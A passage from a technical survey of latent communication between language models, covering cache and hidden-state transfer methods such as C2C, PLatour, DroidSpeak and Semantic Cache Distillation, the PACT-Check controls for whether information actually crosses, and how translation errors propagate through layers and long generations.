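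Khare's method, CacheFuse, also needs no training, but it combines caches from models of different sizes. It takes a weighted average of two caches of the same shape. When Qwen3-4B used an equal mix of its own cache and Qwen3-8B's, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, compared with 85.0% for Qwen3-8B alone. Khare chose the best weight using results on the test questions, which favours the method somewhat, but most of the weights he tried gave accuracy several points higher than the 4B model alone.

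For most pairs, accuracy fell towards chance when the source's cache replaced the target's whole cache. But Qwen3-4B answered 83.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly from Qwen3-8B's unconverted cache, compared with 87.0% from its own. Qwen3-8B answered 39.2% correctly from Qwen3-4B's cache. These two models must share some of their coordinates, as the Qwen models that could exchange recurrent states apparently do.

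### Text or caches

Text has practical advantages that none of these methods match. Any model can read it, including one available only through a company's interface that does not expose the model's cache. It needs no training for each pair of models. People can also read it, so someone overseeing a group of agents can check what one told another. Liu and colleagues call text portable and interpretable, and leave what XKV's messages contain to future work.

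Advocates of cache sharing reply that text is slow and loses detail. The source model has to generate its message one token at a time, and the message may omit facts the receiver needs. In the KVComm tests, the source was not given the question, so its message could leave out relevant facts, while its cache could pass on the documents' contents more fully. Newer methods also train fewer parameters, down from 478 million for C2C to under five million for XKV. Fu and colleagues have tried a shared space like Dery's, with one projector for each source and one fuser for each target.

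The speed advantage is well supported, but the accuracy advantage is less certain because the text systems used for comparison were often weak. Fu prompted the source to write one sentence of background knowledge without solving the question, although its cache could still contain the answer. The text systems in the C2C, LCF-X and XKV experiments also had no training comparable to the adapters'. In Du's household tasks, a receiver fine-tuned on written plans did nearly as well as one that received internal states.

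Even without training, sending text sometimes worked better than transferring caches. In Khare's tests, messages from Qwen3-4B helped Qwen3-8B more than cache averaging did on all four benchmarks, by up to two points. In Liu's tests, Gemma 3 1B reached an F1 of 21.9 on MuSiQue with text from Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 12.2 with XKV.

Fu and colleagues also suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because the models exchange no explicit text. This argument is weak, given how much of a prompt Kvedaras and Rasymas recovered from caches with a linear map.

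A system can also combine text with cache fusion. Fu's group gave the GSM8K solver the written explanation and fused the caches for both the problem and the explanation. The solver then solved 78.0% of the problems, about 15 points more than with either method alone.

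## When a large model reads and a small one writes: testing whether information crosses

In the Cache-to-Cache (C2C) tests, Qwen3-4B alone was more accurate than the smaller target was with its help. It was also about as fast, because the answers were short. When answers are long, though, a large model may spend much longer writing the solution than reading the problem, so some researchers have a large source read the prompt and a small target write the whole answer. The source's computation then doesn't increase with the length of the answer, and the researchers hope the target writes a better answer than it would alone.

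Bergner, Skliar and colleagues proposed an early version, LLM-to-SLM, in *Think Big, Generate Quick* (2024). A large model encodes the prompt, and a small model uses the encoding to guide its writing. On translation and summarisation, the pair was up to four times as fast as the large model and scored 1% to 2% lower. The large models were encoder–decoders, an older design with a separate part for reading the input.

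In 2026 the start-up Mostik made a more ambitious claim for a bridge between GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen3.5 with four billion. According to the company's website, cited in Shen and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, the bridge closed 47% of the gap between the two models on mathematics and coding. If the small model scored 60% and the large one 90%, for example, the pair would score about 74%. ИноСМИ's *Западу такое и не снилось* (2026), a Russian translation of a WIRED article by Will Knight, puts the cost of the hybrid at a twentieth of GLM-5.2's. Knight also reports that the company would not describe its entry for ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning contest it hoped to win.

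Mostik's system is closed, and the company has not disclosed its training data. It is also unclear whether one bridge serves both mathematics and coding. Outsiders therefore cannot test how much of the 47% depends on GLM-5.2's reading of the questions.

### PLatour

Shen's group built an open system of the same kind, called PLatour. While both models read the prompt, PLatour takes the state entering a source layer, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the state entering a target layer:

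h̃ₗ(t) = hₗ(t) + Wₗ · sₘ(t)

Here hₗ(t) is the target's state for token t at layer l, sₘ(t) is the source's state at layer m, and Wₗ is the trained matrix for that target layer. PLatour pairs layers by relative depth. The addition applies to every prompt token except the last. The target's later layers process the changed states and build the cache from them. The source is not used once the answer begins.

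Both models stay frozen, and reinforcement learning trains the matrices, which start at zero. For each training question, the target writes eight answers, and an answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training method, GRPO, makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

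If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. The reward depends only on the answers, so training favours any change to the target that makes it answer correctly, whether or not the change uses what the source has read.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The source was Qwen3-235B, and the target was Qwen3-1.7B, which reasoned in writing before answering. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The source produced the written note under instructions to explain the problem without solving it.

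| Test | Target alone | C2C | PLatour | Written note | Source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.43 | 41.01 | 69.29 | 40.77 | 58.04 |
| GSM8K | 80.86 | 75.09 | 89.35 | 90.30 | 94.35 |
| MATH500 | 73.40 | 64.60 | 78.20 | 76.10 | 89.70 |

PLatour improved the target on all three tests, while C2C did not improve it on any. On chemistry, PLatour also beat its source by 11 points, an early sign that the gain did not come only from the source's knowledge.

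To compare PLatour with Mostik, Shen and colleagues used the same Qwen3.5 target but a source of only 35 billion parameters. PLatour scored 74.6% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with Mostik's reported 70.7%, and also scored higher on three coding tests. The training data probably differed, and 53 of the 135 AIME problems were in PLatour's training set. However, PLatour scored slightly higher, 75.6%, on the 80 problems that did not overlap with its training data. A 397-billion-parameter source gave worse results than the 35-billion one after its training became unstable.

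#### Hidden states or caches

PLatour sends hidden states rather than keys and values, partly because many newer models have recurrent layers with no keys and values to add to. Hidden states also gave higher accuracy. With Qwen3-30B as the source and Qwen3-4B as the target, sending hidden states raised MATH500 accuracy from 84.6% to 88.1%, while mapping keys and values raised it to 86.0%.

A second comparison, on GSM8K, started from C2C and changed one feature at a time. It used Qwen3-8B as the source and written solutions instead of rewards for training.

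| Bridge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (target alone) | 80.86 |
| C2C | 75.85 |
| C2C with linear maps | 75.63 |
| The same, starting from zero | 79.87 |
| The same, with each layer's changes passed on to later layers | 82.22 |
| Hidden states | 83.62 |

Most of the improvement came from starting at zero and from letting later layers respond to earlier changes. Using hidden states added only 1.4 points. Shen's group suggest that hidden states help because the target computes its own keys and values from a single changed state, which keeps them consistent with each other. But these experiments measured only accuracy, so hidden states could also help because they are a better place to adjust the target, whatever the source sends.

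### A bridge that carries nothing

A trained bridge can improve the target without any information from the source. The simplest case is self-communication, in which the target is its own source. If the bridge takes the target's current state h as its input, then

h̃ = h + W·h = (I + W)·h

where I is the identity matrix. This is a linear adapter, a standard way to fine-tune a frozen model by inserting a small trained layer.

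Suppose the toy model, whose state holds the scores for "yes" and "no", answers "yes" too often. A question whose correct answer is "no" produces the state (3, 2). If W subtracts half of the first number and leaves the second unchanged, the state becomes (1.5, 2) and the model correctly answers "no". A question whose correct answer is "yes" might produce (6, 2), which becomes (3, 2), so the answer is still "yes". The model has become more accurate without receiving any new information about the questions.

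Much the same can happen with a separate source. Earlier experiments showed that a linear map M often recovers a good part of the target's state from the source's, so that M·s ≈ h. Training can then arrive at W = A·M for some matrix A, which gives

h̃ = h + A·M·s ≈ (I + A)·h

The source is now running, but the bridge uses it only to get a rough copy of the target's own state. This works better the more alike the two models are. A bridge can also use whatever is constant in the source's states. If the source state s is the same for every question, W·s is a fixed vector, and adding it steers the target in the same direction every time.

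Stitching researchers kept their maps weak so that the maps could not solve the task themselves. PLatour's maps are also linear, but there is one at every layer. For Qwen3-1.7B with the 235B source, they have 235 million weights in total, about 14% as many as the target model, which leaves ample room for adaptation.

### Four controls

Shen and colleagues therefore propose four controls, together called PACT-Check. The first two change the input to an already trained bridge, and the other two need separate training.

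1. With dummy input, the bridge receives average source states, computed in advance from 500 training prompts. It receives them only at the parts of the prompt that are the same for every question, such as the instructions, so the source does not need to run.
2. With irrelevant input, the source reads an unrelated question with the same number of tokens, while the target reads the right one.
3. In self-communication, the researchers train a new bridge with a copy of the target as the source.
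4. For the trained-receiver control, they train the target itself on the task and use no bridge.

The PACT-Score is the system's accuracy minus that of the best control. The table gives the results for PLatour with the 235B source.

| Set-up | Chemistry | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 41.43 | 80.86 | 73.40 |
| PLatour | 69.29 | 89.35 | 78.20 |
| Dummy input | 52.44 | 87.76 | 78.20 |
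| Irrelevant input | 62.68 | 89.12 | 78.55 |
| Self-communication | 60.95 | 88.06 | 80.95 |
| Trained target | 65.95 | 88.53 | 82.25 |
| PACT-Score | +3.34 | +0.23 | −4.05 |

On GSM8K, PLatour kept 97% of its gain when given states from an unrelated question. The remaining 0.23 points correspond to about three of the 1,319 questions. With dummy input, which doesn't require the 235B model, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The bridge had evidently learned to adapt the target model, and the source model's processing of the problem contributed almost nothing.

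Chemistry is the only long-answer test that PLatour passes, and Shen's group take it as evidence of useful transfer. Replacing the source's states with those for an unrelated question lowered the score by 6.6 points, so the bridge used something specific to the question. But PLatour beat the trained target by only 3.34 points, or about seven of the 210 questions, and the paper gives no confidence interval for this margin. The choice of source mattered little. Qwen3-8B alone scored 41.1%, no better than the untrained target, yet PLatour reached 68.4% with it as the source, less than a point below the result with the 235B model. Most of the 28-point gain over the untrained target must therefore come from training on this kind of question.

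The results that beat Mostik's also fail the test. The mathematics column averages scores on the 80 AIME problems and two other competitions, and the coding column averages scores on three tests.

| Set-up | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B alone | 48.90 | 62.87 |
| PLatour with the 35B source | 63.32 | 79.73 |
| Dummy input | 63.15 | 79.81 |
| Irrelevant input | 63.36 | 79.29 |
| Self-communication | 57.70 | 79.81 |
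| Trained target | 64.51 | 80.72 |

The trained target also scored 77.0% on the full AIME set and 80.7% on coding, where Mostik reports 70.7% and 74.1%. A four-billion-parameter model can therefore reach Mostik's scores without a source model, so closing 47% of the gap is not by itself evidence of transfer. Mostik's bridge may still carry information, but nobody outside the company has run the controls on it.

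A negative PACT-Score does not prove that no information crossed. Training the whole target changes far more weights than training a bridge, so that control could score higher even if the bridge carried something useful. The best of several controls may also be best partly by chance. A more direct test would add a bridge to a target that had already had the same training. The irrelevant-input control avoids this problem because it uses the same trained bridge. On mathematics and coding, it left PLatour's accuracy almost unchanged.

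A large drop with irrelevant input can overstate how much the bridge helps. When Shen's group trained PLatour on written solutions instead of rewards, irrelevant input cut its GSM8K accuracy from 85.6% to 0.8%. The target scores 80.9% with no bridge, so the wrong states disrupted the target as well as removing any benefit. Training the target alone with rewards reached 88.5%, more than this version of PLatour achieved with the right states.

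### Where information does cross

The same controls give different results when the target must answer immediately with a single letter. The table shows ARC-Challenge accuracy with the 235B source. Here, PLatour and C2C were trained on the correct answers, and KV-Lingo was trained on the target's own responses.

| System | Right input | Dummy input | Irrelevant input | PACT-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
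| PLatour | 95.56 | 75.68 | 24.57 | +14.50 |
| C2C | 92.75 | 76.02 | 46.84 | +11.69 |
| KV-Lingo | 91.21 | 74.83 | 24.66 | +10.15 |

The target alone scored 74.2%, and training it without a source never brought it above 81.1%. All three systems also passed the test on MMLU-Redux, by 16 to 22 points. KV-Lingo is trained only to make the translated cache reproduce the target's own predictions, yet the target was far more accurate with that cache than when it read the question itself. An imperfect translation can therefore give the target some of the source's greater accuracy.

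The two kinds of task may differ because a large model can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question while reading it. Its states then already contain the answer, which may be all that is transferred to the small model. A mathematics problem takes many steps of written work, which the large model has not done when it finishes reading.

Even single-letter tests can be misleading. On the chemistry questions without written reasoning, PLatour raised accuracy from 39% to 79%, well above the source's 56%, but self-communication did slightly better.

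### Controls in earlier work

Some earlier systems had partial controls. Fu and colleagues ran C2C with a copy of the target as the source, which leaves a margin of only about a point and a half under the PACT-Score's rule. Du's group tested Interlat with states from another task. The comparisons for LCF-X and XKV do not separate the source's contribution from the effect of training on the task.

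Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, surveyed seven systems and concluded that none had separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. That is slightly too harsh on Interlat, given the test with states from another task, but it fits most of the field.

#### Swapping the caches

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) swapped caches between test questions in trained systems without retraining them. In one experiment, only the source read a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented seven-letter word. The target then had to choose the name paired with a given word. It could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right, unless information from the list reached it through the cache. The target was Qwen3-8B throughout. The figures are percentages of correct answers over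 three runs of 500 questions.

| System | Right cache | Another question's cache | Cache of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 2 |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 |
| C2C | 23 | 23 | 6 |

LatentMAS places the whole cache of one copy of a model in front of another copy's cache. It passed on the list perfectly. When the wrong cache was used, about 64% of the answers matched the wrong list. KVComm, which shared 11 of 36 layers here, passed on a little information. C2C, the only one of the three that connects different models, passed on no detectable information, although the target model did much worse when the cache contained only zeros.

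The C2C result is narrow. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version, with Qwen2.5-7B as the source, and that kind of fuser trains on texts that both models have read. An arbitrary string of letters is also harder to convey than a choice among four options, and C2C conveyed such choices successfully in Shen's tests.

On ordinary benchmarks, where the target also receives the question, even LatentMAS gained almost nothing from the right question's cache. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% whether the cache came from the right question or another one. On a medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The target depended on having a normal cache in front of its own, but which question that cache came from hardly mattered. For all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, the benefit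 of the right cache was statistically smaller than the 2.8-point advantage over text that LatentMAS reports.

Zhang and Emu examined the same system by splitting its effect on accuracy into two parts:

total effect = effect of another question's message + extra effect of the right message

On MATH500, Qwen3-4B gained 15.0 points in total. A message from another question accounted for 8.3 of these, and the right message added the other 6.7. Qwen3-8B gained 10.0 points, only 1.9 of which came from having the right message. On GSM8K, the 4B model had a net loss of one point, because it lost 6.2 points from receiving a message at all and gained 5.2 from receiving the right one. On that benchmark, a message that the target generated for itself worked about as well as the one from the separate agent.

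These samples had only 40 to 100 questions, and the interval for the 6.7-point figure runs from 0.4 to 12.5. For the 4B model on GSM8K, Cheng's audit used five runs of 500 questions and put the benefit of the right cache at 1.5 points, which is probably more accurate. LatentMAS connects copies of one model and needs no trained bridge, yet in both audits much of its effect on some tests did not depend on the content of the message. Zhang and Xin (2026) tested transfer between different models. They sent hidden states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M through a trained linear layer, and the larger model did not benefit on questions that require combining several facts.

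## How a mapping error travels through the target's layers

A translated cache contains a small error for almost every token at almost every layer. The harm these errors do depends on the target's layers, which can enlarge an error, cancel part of it or be unaffected by it.

When the target processes a new token, an error in one layer's cache changes the token's query at the next layer. If a translator supplies the cache entries for every layer, a mistake at layer 5 does not affect the entries at layer 20, and the error moves up only through the new token's residual stream. Mixture-of-Translators (MoT) translates only one block of layers. The target computes the cache entries above that block from states the translation has already altered, so the error also spreads through the cache.

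### Growth and correction

Lee and colleagues, who developed MoT, analyse this with a simplified model in which each layer adds the output of a function F to the activation:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The shift sₗ is the difference between the activation at layer l with the native cache, hₗ, and the activation with the translated one, ĥₗ. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other gives

sₗ = sₗ₋₁ + [Fₗ(hₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(ĥₗ₋₁)]

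Lee and colleagues assume that a change in the input of F changes its output by at most δ times as much. Each layer can then multiply the shift by at most 1 + δ. If the first translated layer is a and the last layer of the model is L,

‖s_L‖ ≤ (1 + δ)^(L − a) · ‖s_a‖

With δ = 0.1, for example, a shift could grow 17-fold over 30 layers but only 2.6-fold over 10. This growth, called propagation error, is a reason to translate late layers.

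Translating late has a drawback too. The layers above the translated block can push the activation back towards its native value, and a late block leaves fewer layers to do so. Lee's group call the result correction-deficit error. If b is the last translated layer, they split the final shift into a part along the direction of s_b and a part at right angles to it:

‖s_L‖² = d²·‖s_b‖² + β²

Here d is the fraction of the original shift that remains, and β is the length of the part of the final shift at right angles to the original. Suppose the block leaves a shift of (4, 0) and the later layers add (−3, 1). The final shift is (1, 1), so d is 0.25 and β is 1. If the block ends at the model's last layer, no later layer can correct the shift, so d is 1.

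To test this, Lee and colleagues translated the cache of GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, into its own format. They translated a block of six neighbouring layers at a time, moving the block from the bottom of the model to the top. The loss was lowest when the block was in the middle and higher towards either end. As the block moved up, d increased and β hardly changed.

The bound alone does not predict this curve, because it is only an upper limit and the same assumption lets later layers either enlarge the shift or remove it. With δ = 0.1, eight remaining layers would be enough to cancel it completely. The bound also covers only the shift from the first translated layer, not the errors that the rest of the block adds. Another possible explanation for the curve is that GPT-2's first and last layers are harder to translate. One small model and seven block positions are weak evidence about where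 to translate in a model with 64 layers. For MoT, Lee's group try each position with a single translator and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, rather than relying on the theory.

MoT's routing and its context correction loss sharply reduced both the shift inside the block and the final shift. The improvement came from a smaller initial error and a smaller β. The later layers did not become better at correcting the error, and d rose slightly.

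### The direction of an error

The bound depends only on the size of a shift, but attention reacts to some directions much more than to others. Suppose an attention head in the target produces two queries, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the native key for "7314" is (1, 1). With the query (3, 1), this key scores 4. If the only other token scores 2, "7314" receives 88% of the attention. Two translated keys with the same squared error have very different effects:

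| Key for "7314" | Squared error | Score | Attention on "7314" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), native | 0 | 4 | 88% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 27% |

Heo and colleagues measure this effect as error concentration. They weight the key error in each direction by how large the target's queries are in that direction, then divide the total by the average error. In the example, the queries' squared components are 1 in the first direction and 9 in the second, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The error in (1, 0) has a concentration of 0.2 and the error in (0, 1) a concentration of 1.8. An error spread evenly over both directions would have a concentration of 1. For values, the weights come from the attention each token receives, because an error in a value does little harm if its token receives little attention.

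A whole map can be judged by the cosine similarity between the target's attention outputs with the translated cache and with its native one. Across the same 12 tests, retention on HellaSwag had a correlation of 0.57 with this similarity and −0.20 with the R² of the keys. With only 12 tests, the 95% interval for the 0.57 runs from about 0 to 0.86, so attention similarity is a promising measure but not yet a reliable one. Computing it also requires a fitted map and the target's native cache, so it cannot be used to predict in advance which pairs will work.

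Individual pairs give stronger evidence that R² can be misleading. The Llama 8B and 70B pair and the Ministral 3B and 8B pair both had a key R² of 0.84 on the fitting texts. The Ministral pair retained 93% of its HellaSwag accuracy in both directions. The Llama pair retained 94% from the small model to the large one, but only 37% from large to small.

Heo's group tried replacing the linear maps with neural networks, one for each target head. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on the same squared error. The R² values in the table are for keys on the HellaSwag text itself.

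| Source → target | R², linear | R², neural network | Retention, linear (%) | Retention, neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | −0.10 | 0.67 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | −7.81 | −0.19 | 68.0 | 92.3 |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | −3.22 | −0.14 | 58.7 | 95.5 |

For Ministral 3B → 8B, the linear map predicted the keys slightly worse than always guessing their average would have, yet the target kept 93% of its accuracy. The neural network removed most of that error, but accuracy fell slightly. Most of the key error in this pair was evidently in parts of the keys that had little effect on accuracy.

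The two failing pairs are harder to interpret. Heo and colleagues attribute the gains of 24 and 37 points to a change in where the error lies. The error became less concentrated, and the similarity of attention outputs rose by 0.41 and 0.48. But the error also shrank relative to the variance of the keys, from 8.81 to 1.19 in one pair and from 4.22 to 1.14 in the other. Because size and direction changed together, the experiment cannot show that direction alone produced the gains. The negative R² values also show that these linear maps failed to generalise from the fitting texts to HellaSwag, which helps explain why R² on the fitting texts was a poor guide.

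### Restoring one layer at a time

A more direct way to find harmful errors is to remove them one layer at a time. In their swap-in test, Kvedaras and Rasymas built a translated and a native cache for each prompt, then replaced one layer of the translated cache with its native version. If performance recovers, the error in that layer was responsible. As a check, they replaced every layer, which lowered the KL divergence to 0.003 nats.

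This test identified the translated latents as the source of Kimi-Linear's failure to copy access codes. The table gives the results on 40 prompts for the translator without token information.

| Native part of the cache | Exact recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Attention layer 15 | 58 |
| Attention layer 19 | 100 |
| Attention layer 23 | 80 |
| Any other single attention layer | 18 or less |
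| All 20 recurrent states | 3 |

When only layer 19 used native entries, the layers below it still used translated ones, so the target's queries at layer 19 carried any error accumulated in those layers. The target still copied the code perfectly. For this task, error in the entries stored at layer 19 mattered far more than error arriving from the layers below.

Overall output quality did not depend on one layer in this way. In the version with token identities, the best single replacement lowered the KL divergence only from 0.082 to 0.070. Restoring all seven attention layers gave 0.087 and restoring all the recurrent states gave 0.096, neither a significant change. Kvedaras and Rasymas had trained the translations of the two parts together, so errors in one part may offset errors in the other, in which case correcting only one would remove that balance. Restoring either part did help between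 Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, where native attention layers cut the divergence from 0.016 to 0.008 and native recurrent states cut it to 0.010.

### Recomputing the sensitive layers

If a few layers cause most of the damage, the target can compute those layers itself. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) applies this idea to models fine-tuned from the same base model. Their caches have the same shape, and DroidSpeak copies the cache for most layers without translating it.

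Copying the whole cache lowered the target's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than half for most of the eight model pairs. Liu and colleagues then copied one layer at a time while the target computed all the others. On average, only 11% of layers were critical, meaning that copying one of them lowered the F1 score by more than 10%. The critical layers differed between model pairs but were largely the same for different inputs.

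To recompute a layer in the middle of the model, such as layer 16, the target needs the activations that enter that layer for every prompt token. Normally it would have to run all the layers below to get them. DroidSpeak uses the source's activations at that point instead. But these come from a model with different weights, so they introduce their own error, which passes through the recomputed layers.

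In one pair, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing only these seven would require the source's activations at three points. Recomputing all 12 layers from 16 to 27 takes more work but needs them at only one, and the output error was much lower. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes a single continuous block:

1. Before deployment, it tries different blocks on 50 HotpotQA examples and looks for the smallest one that keeps quality within 5% of the target's own. For one pair of 32-layer models, 11 layers were enough. The search takes about three hours on one A100 GPU, or one hour if it tests layers in twos.
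2. For a new prompt, the source first sends its activations for the block's first layer. For 10,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B these take up 0.08 GB, compared with 1.2 GB for the full cache.
3. The target starts recomputing the block while the cache for the other layers is still arriving.

Prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as when the target read the whole prompt, with little loss of quality. A test cluster could handle up to four times as many requests. At similar speeds, quality was on average 16% higher than with CacheBlend, which recomputes selected tokens instead of selected layers. A block chosen on one dataset could also be used on others, where it scored at most four points below a block chosen on the dataset itself. Liu and colleagues caution that the method may not work for every pair of siblings, since it requires that only a few layers be sensitive.

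### Patching layers without recomputing them

*Semantic Cache Distillation* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses models of the same architecture, but predicts the sensitive layers instead of recomputing them. For most layers, the source compresses its keys and values into short codes, and linear maps expand the codes into the target's format. Six layers receive a patch, for which the source sends a compressed version of the normalised activations that enter attention. A small neural network uses this to predict the target's corresponding activations, and the target's own matrices turn them into keys and values.

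Their analysis extends the idea of a growing shift by letting every translated layer add a new error:

‖eₗ₊₁‖ ≤ αₗ·‖eₗ‖ + βₗ·εₗ

Here eₗ is the error in the activation, εₗ is the error in that layer's translated cache, and αₗ and βₗ bound how strongly the layer passes on each error. (This β is unrelated to the one in Lee's equation.) At a patched layer, the patch's own error replaces the accumulated error. Suppose α is 1.1, each layer adds an error of 1, and a patch leaves an error of 1. After 32 layers without patches, the bound is 201, but five layers after a patch it is only 7.7.

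The analysis assumes this reset. A patch supplies better keys and values for the prompt at one layer, but it does not replace a new token's residual stream, which still carries errors from the layers below. A patch may therefore stop less of the accumulated error than the bound implies.

The patches improved the results. The table shows F1 scores on CMRC 2018, a set of Chinese reading comprehension questions, for a transfer from MistralLite to Mistral 7B. The "DroidSpeak-style" row is Ma's own version of DroidSpeak.

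| Method | F1 | Time to first token (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Target reads the prompt | 0.811 | 332 |
| Source cache copied unchanged | 0.273 | 146 |
| DroidSpeak-style recomputation | 0.705 | 199 |
| Codes without patches | 0.642 | 118 |
| Codes with six patches | 0.785 | 125 |

Ma and colleagues fitted the maps on prompts from the same dataset, which favours their method. But patches also helped on Wikipedia text, where perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) fell from 6.79 without patches to 5.97 with one, 5.33 with three and 4.82 with eight. The target's own cache gave 4.15. A pair of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models gave similar results, with an F1 of 0.847 compared with 0.876 for the target's own cache.

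The speed-up is harder to assess. In the timings on Wikipedia text, the source read the prompt in 78 ms, but the target took 271 ms to read it and produce a token. Producing the first token took only about 21 ms in the other set-ups. The two models have the same architecture, so much of the transfer's speed advantage probably comes from a difference in how or where they ran. If the target read as fast as the source, it would start answering after about 99 ms, sooner than the 124 ms the patched transfer took.

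### Reading the end of the prompt again

Kvedaras and Rasymas tested a repair that works on tokens instead of layers. The target receives a translated cache for the first 95% of the prompt and computes the cache entries for the last 5% itself, though it still attends to the translated entries when doing so.

For the transfer from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear, this raised the F1 score on CoQA from 0.526 to 0.657, compared with 0.726 for the native cache. Much of the gain probably comes from shorter outputs, since the share of outputs containing the correct answer had already been at the native level. Between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, the KL divergence fell from 0.016 to 0.011. With a 32,000-token prompt, the target started answering after 580 ms, compared with 6,000 ms when it processed the whole prompt.

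Reading more of the prompt did not always help. When Kimi-Linear read the last half, it took as long as reading the whole prompt, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by nine points. Kvedaras and Rasymas attribute the fall to the test's short prompts, where the boundary between translated and native entries fell inside the question. Rereading the end of a prompt has a practical advantage over DroidSpeak and *Semantic Cache Distillation* because it needs only the text and the translated cache. Those methods need activations from the source, which ordinary serving software discards.

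## Whether errors compound over a long generation

A translated cache covers only the prompt. The target model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A small error in the cache could therefore lead to a slightly wrong token, which could make later tokens worse, until a long answer has little to do with the question.

### Inherited errors and fresh errors

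Transfer methods differ in how often they introduce errors. *BridgeKV* does so once per request, when a trained module converts the larger model's cache of the prompt for the smaller model. The smaller model then appends its own keys and values for each token it writes. The converted entries don't change, so any errors in them affect every later token that attends to them. If the key for "7314" is slightly wrong, every later token that looks up the access code uses the same wrong key.

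StitchLLM runs the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another, so every generated token passes through the stitch between them. Each pass introduces an error. The upper layers compute the token's keys and values from the result, so each generated token adds a faulty entry to the cache. Under cache translation, the target model computes the new entries itself, but from hidden states that already depend on the faulty prompt entries.

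A simple recursion shows when such errors matter. Let d(t) be the deviation from the native computation after t tokens, a the factor by which each step multiplies the existing deviation, and e the fresh error at each step:

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + e

If the deviation starts at zero, then after n tokens it is e·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a), or n·e if a is 1. The table uses e = 0.01. Its last column shows how a single initial error of 0.01 changes if no more error is added.

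| a | After 10 tokens | After 100 | After 1,000 | Single error, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 20,958 | 210 |

With a at 0.9, the deviation levels off at 0.1 however long the answer is. With a at 1.01, it grows without limit, even after a single error. Whether the model damps or amplifies a deviation therefore matters more than how often errors enter. Short tests are a poor guide because the last two rows look the same after ten tokens.

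A faulty prompt cache falls between the two kinds of injection. The error enters once, but the target model reads it again at every step, so it acts like a constant e with a fixed direction. Its effect may weaken as the answer grows and later tokens attend more to the answer than to the prompt.

The recursion is only a rough approximation, because the deviation has to pass through the choice of each token. Suppose the target gives "7314" a probability of 90% with its native cache and 85% with the translated one. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes "7314" either way, and the error doesn't affect the text. If the error is large enough to make "7341" more likely, the target writes that instead. No single value of *a* describes this step, because it can remove small deviations and abruptly amplify larger ones.

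Speculative decoding is a small example of repeated errors. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large one then checks them together. The drafter has no states from the large model for the tokens it has just drafted, so it continues from its own estimates of those states. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) reports that for one drafter the acceptance rate fell from 59% early in a draft to 46% later on. Training this drafter on its own drifting states raised the average accepted length only from 2.18 to 2.23 tokens, so drift may explain only part of the fall, since later tokens are also harder to guess. The errors cannot accumulate for long because the large model's check corrects the drafter every few tokens.

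### The argument that long answers must fail

In a 2023 talk, *Do Large Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that errors doom every model that writes one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

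P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. The formula rests on three premises:

- Every token has the same probability of being an error.
- An error at one token does not change the probability of an error at the next.
- An answer that has gone wrong never recovers.

If these assumptions hold, even a very good cache translator would eventually ruin a long answer, because any increase it causes in e applies at every token.

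Work on exposure bias suggests that the second premise may be too optimistic. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term. A model trained with teacher forcing learns to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own output. After a mistake, that output is unlike anything in its training, so the model may be more likely to make another.

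Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out the cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, which studies programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays on the expert's path. In the worst case, one error leaves it lost, and it gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most about

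ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

If a learner never recovers from a mistake, its expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the number of steps, T. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT², where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this learner would make about five wrong steps on average, while one that recovered at once would make 0.1.

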